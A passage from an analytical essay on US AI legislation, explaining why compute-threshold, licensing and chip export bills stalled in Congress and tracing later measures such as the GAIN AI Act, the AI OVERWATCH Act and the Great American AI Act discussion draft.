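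The better evidence on jurisdiction comes from 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Semafor report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Committee chairs plausibly felt the same way in 2024, but that is an inference.

### Whether the executive order made a law seem unnecessary

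From January 2024, BIS collected reports on large models and computing clusters under Executive Order 14110. Senators might reasonably have seen little reason to spend time on legislation requiring what companies already had to do.

The timing doesn't fit this explanation very well. Romney's group published its framework almost six months after the order and started from the order's threshold, so the order seems to have encouraged that proposal. The framework would also have required a license before release, which the order did not.

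President Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 provides a better test of whether the order had been holding back legislation. If it had, demand for a statute should have revived after the revocation. Blumenthal and Hawley waited eight months to introduce their bill, and it was still in committee more than a year later.

Remote access is a second test, because the executive branch had a gap there that it wanted Congress to fill. The Biden administration helped revise H.R. 8152. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, told the Senate Banking Committee in his June 2026 testimony, *AI and the American Dream*, that after the bill failed, the Biden administration issued its own restriction on remote access in its final days, and the Trump administration undid it without a replacement. By the time he testified, Lawler's second bill had been before the committee for five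 months. Commerce issued an interim rule on the same loophole on 16 November 2026, but congressional leaders still went on to add remote-access language to the defense bill.

Romney's group took the number for its threshold from President Biden's executive order, which may have given Republicans who disliked the order a reason to dislike the threshold.

### Who opposed what

In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Executive Order 14110, which they described as dangerous and an obstacle to innovation. In September Ted Cruz attacked the order in his letter to RAND. In November Republicans won the White House and both chambers of Congress, and Cruz was in line to chair the Commerce Committee.

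S. 5616 was introduced six weeks after that election and used the order's threshold and much of its wording. In the last days of a Congress, the Senate passes most of its lesser bills by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block by objecting. Cruz would probably have objected to S. 5616, but no objection is on record because nobody asked the Senate to pass it. There was no time left to pass the bill in any case.

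Republican opposition is also only part of the explanation. Romney, Moran and Hawley, who backed some of the proposals, were all Republicans. The Republican platform came too late to affect H.R. 4683 in 2023, and two months after the platform came out, a Republican House passed a Republican's bill on remote access.

IBM opposed licensing, and Nvidia's chief scientist testified against treating chips as a chokepoint, but the effects of company objections are mostly undocumented. These objections may have discouraged senators from writing a licensing bill, or they may equally have made no difference, since Microsoft and OpenAI argued the opposite at the same hearings.

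The evidence of influence by open-model advocates is clearer. In May 2024 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8152 and, six days later, H.R. 8315, which the committee's chairman had sponsored. Democrats supported both bills and the administration advised on them, but only H.R. 8152 reached the floor.

The most visible difference between H.R. 8315 and H.R. 8152 is that the American Civil Liberties Union and its allies objected to H.R. 8315 as a threat to open models. The House used suspension of the rules for H.R. 8152, a procedure it usually reserves for bills with little opposition, so the dispute over open models plausibly kept H.R. 8315 off the floor. The committee's 43–3 vote for H.R. 8315 the day after the groups sent their letter is some evidence against this, since the warning evidently swayed few members.

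### Doubts about compute and secure chips

Doubts about whether the rules would work influenced members earlier, when they were deciding what to propose. The clearest example is the roadmap, which favored tests of capability over measures of computation.

Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Frazier that she welcomed the roadmap's approach to biological risk. She wanted rules aimed at the specific capabilities of certain systems rather than at proxies such as computing power, so that most work combining AI and biology could continue without restrictions. Her doubt about measuring compute was more awkward for the Romney group than Andrew Ng's, because the group had written its framework largely for people who, like her, worried about biological weapons.

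No bill in the 118th Congress required on-chip mechanisms, and the main reason was probably doubt about whether the technology was ready. Both Murdick and CNAS had said that it needed more work.

Doubts about the bills' substance do not explain well why they failed to advance. H.R. 4683 required no new technology but never got a hearing. H.R. 8315 and H.R. 8152 both left the technical definitions to officials, yet one got much further than the other.

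### The AI provisions that did pass

Congress did enact laws on AI in these two years, mostly in the annual defense authorization acts. The December 2023 act required the Defense Department to set up a bug bounty program that would pay outsiders to find flaws in the foundation models the department was adopting. It also required a study of weaknesses in military AI and a prize competition for technology to detect and watermark AI-generated content. The December 2024 act included a statement of policy on keeping humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons.

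These provisions concern what the government does with AI. They instruct a department that the Armed Services committees already oversee, without needing a new regulator or a definition of a frontier model. The pattern continued in the defense bill that the House passed in July 2026. That bill would create a program for reporting AI incidents within the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. It had no comparable provision imposing broader duties on the companies that train models.

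Congress can use the annual defense authorization act to regulate private companies' exports. It passed the law behind the chip controls as part of that act in 2018. In 1998, it used the act to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets.

Congress could add a chip export bill to the annual defense authorization act more easily than a rule on training runs in Texas. That advantage did not help H.R. 8152 in December 2024, but it became important in the next Congress.

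### The GAIN AI Act

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act comes closest to an experiment on the role of opposition. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, got its provisions into the Senate's defense bill in 2025. Companies would have needed licenses to export chips above certain performance levels to countries such as China. According to MeriTalk, American buyers would have had 15 days before each such sale to decide whether they wanted the chips.

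The measure used chip performance rather than a training compute threshold, and it didn't depend on any unproven security feature. It could bypass the committees, and it had bipartisan support and plenty of time. The Senate passed the defense bill containing it 77–20 in October 2025. Most of the explanations for the failures of 2023 and 2024 therefore don't apply to it.

Banks's bill still failed. Nvidia compared its provisions to the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of chip controls that President Trump had abandoned. The company then led a lobbying effort, with White House backing, to get them out of the final defense bill, and the negotiators removed them. Eastland reports that a year later Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists against the bill.

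Nvidia's campaign against the GAIN AI Act is much better evidence of industry influence than anything available for the 118th Congress, but it doesn't show that lobbying stopped the earlier proposals. Nvidia fought the act because it was about to pass. Most of the earlier proposals never came close enough to passing to justify spending $5 million to stop them.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act caused a public fight among Republicans in January 2026. Its sponsor, Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast, wanted Congress to review sales of advanced chips to China roughly as it reviews major arms sales. David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, endorsed a post claiming the bill would limit the President's authority, and the activist Laura Loomer urged lawmakers to kill it. Mast dismissed the criticism as Nvidia's lobbying talking points,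 according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026).

Banks introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) in the Senate on 30 April, with Warren and four others. Its triggers are measurements of chips:

- A "covered" chip includes any with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, the main limit in BIS's 2023 rule. Lower scores count if the performance density is high enough.
- A chip is also covered if it can move 1,400 gigabytes a second or more to and from its memory.
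- A "restricted" chip generally scores 21,000 or more, with lower limits for chips first marketed after 1 January 2026.

The limits apply to data-center products. An H100 scores about 15,800, so it is covered but not restricted. The memory test would catch the H20, which Nvidia made for China. The H20 scores about 2,370, just under BIS's lower limit of 2,400, but has very fast memory. Feith told the Banking Committee that this memory makes the chip useful for running AI models on a large scale. The bill's sponsors had learned from the A800 and its successors that companies will design chips to fit whatever limit the government sets.

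The Senate text would require BIS to send Congress each proposed license for a covered chip at least 30 days before approving it, and to certify that the sale would not harm national security. It would end existing licenses for buyers in China and the other listed countries, and require BIS to refuse all new ones until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race.

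By early December 2026, the bill was part of a package that congressional leaders had agreed to add to the defense bill. Accounts of its final form differ. Lau and colleagues describe a revised version that would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Eastland, writing a few days later, describes a ban of at least 18 months on Blackwell-class chips, Nvidia's generation after the H200. The House had passed the defense bill by only 219 to 206, and in July the Senate had failed to get the votes to begin debate on it.

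This bill is at least as strict as the GAIN AI Act, and Banks is behind both. Mostly, the politics around Nvidia changed between them. Evidence of smuggling had also grown. Feith cited an estimate that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China through 2025. The median estimate, about 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing power.

Opponents were still making a serious argument that export controls help foreign competitors. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman regretted the effect of the 1998 satellite rules he had voted for. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American restrictions. He thought chip controls were similarly helping Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000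 a year earlier.

Feith told the committee that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Even if every chip Huawei shipped was its best, 572,000 of them would match only about 70,000 to 115,000 of Nvidia's. The satellite precedent is a good reason to watch Huawei's growth, but in 2026 Huawei was still far from replacing the chips the controls withheld.

Feith also addressed how a politician could oppose regulation at home and support it at the border. He said a light-touch domestic policy had never required the United States to sell strategic technology to hostile powers. Republicans could have held that position in 2024 too. It fits the table better than an objection to all compute or chip provisions would, since a member who held it could vote for H.R. 8152 and oppose S. 5616.

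### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of domestic rules. A discussion draft is legal text that members of Congress circulate for comment before introducing it as a bill. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to join.

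The draft places its strictest duties on "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained the most powerful models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) lists requirements to publish a safety plan and undergo an independent audit every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also exempt companies for three years from state laws on how they build models.

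California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same revenue figure and defines a frontier model by a threshold of 10^26 operations, so the federal draft may well use a compute threshold too. If it does, the revenue test would exempt a startup from the strictest duties even if it spent $70 million on one enormous training run. That addresses the old complaint that licensing protects large companies, but it also means the year's most dangerous model could come from a company too small to require an audit.

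If it had stayed a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so it was split into 11 bills, each addressed to the committee responsible for its subject (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bills on research and standards cleared the Science Committee in July. The rules for frontier developers became the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill for audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July and had not had a hearing by mid-September.

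Committee jurisdiction delayed this proposal, and splitting it into separate bills helped only the easier parts. The research bills advanced first, much as S. 4178 had advanced in 2024 while the duties in the Romney framework had not yet been drafted as legislation.

Its other difficulty was whether to override state laws on frontier models. Few existed in 2024, but by 2026 California, New York and Illinois all had them. Many Republicans wanted a federal bill mainly to override these laws, which was many Democrats' main reason for refusing one. A House Democratic commission on AI criticized the draft as inadequate soon after its release (McGuireWoods, *The Great American AI Act*, 2026). By 1 December Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.
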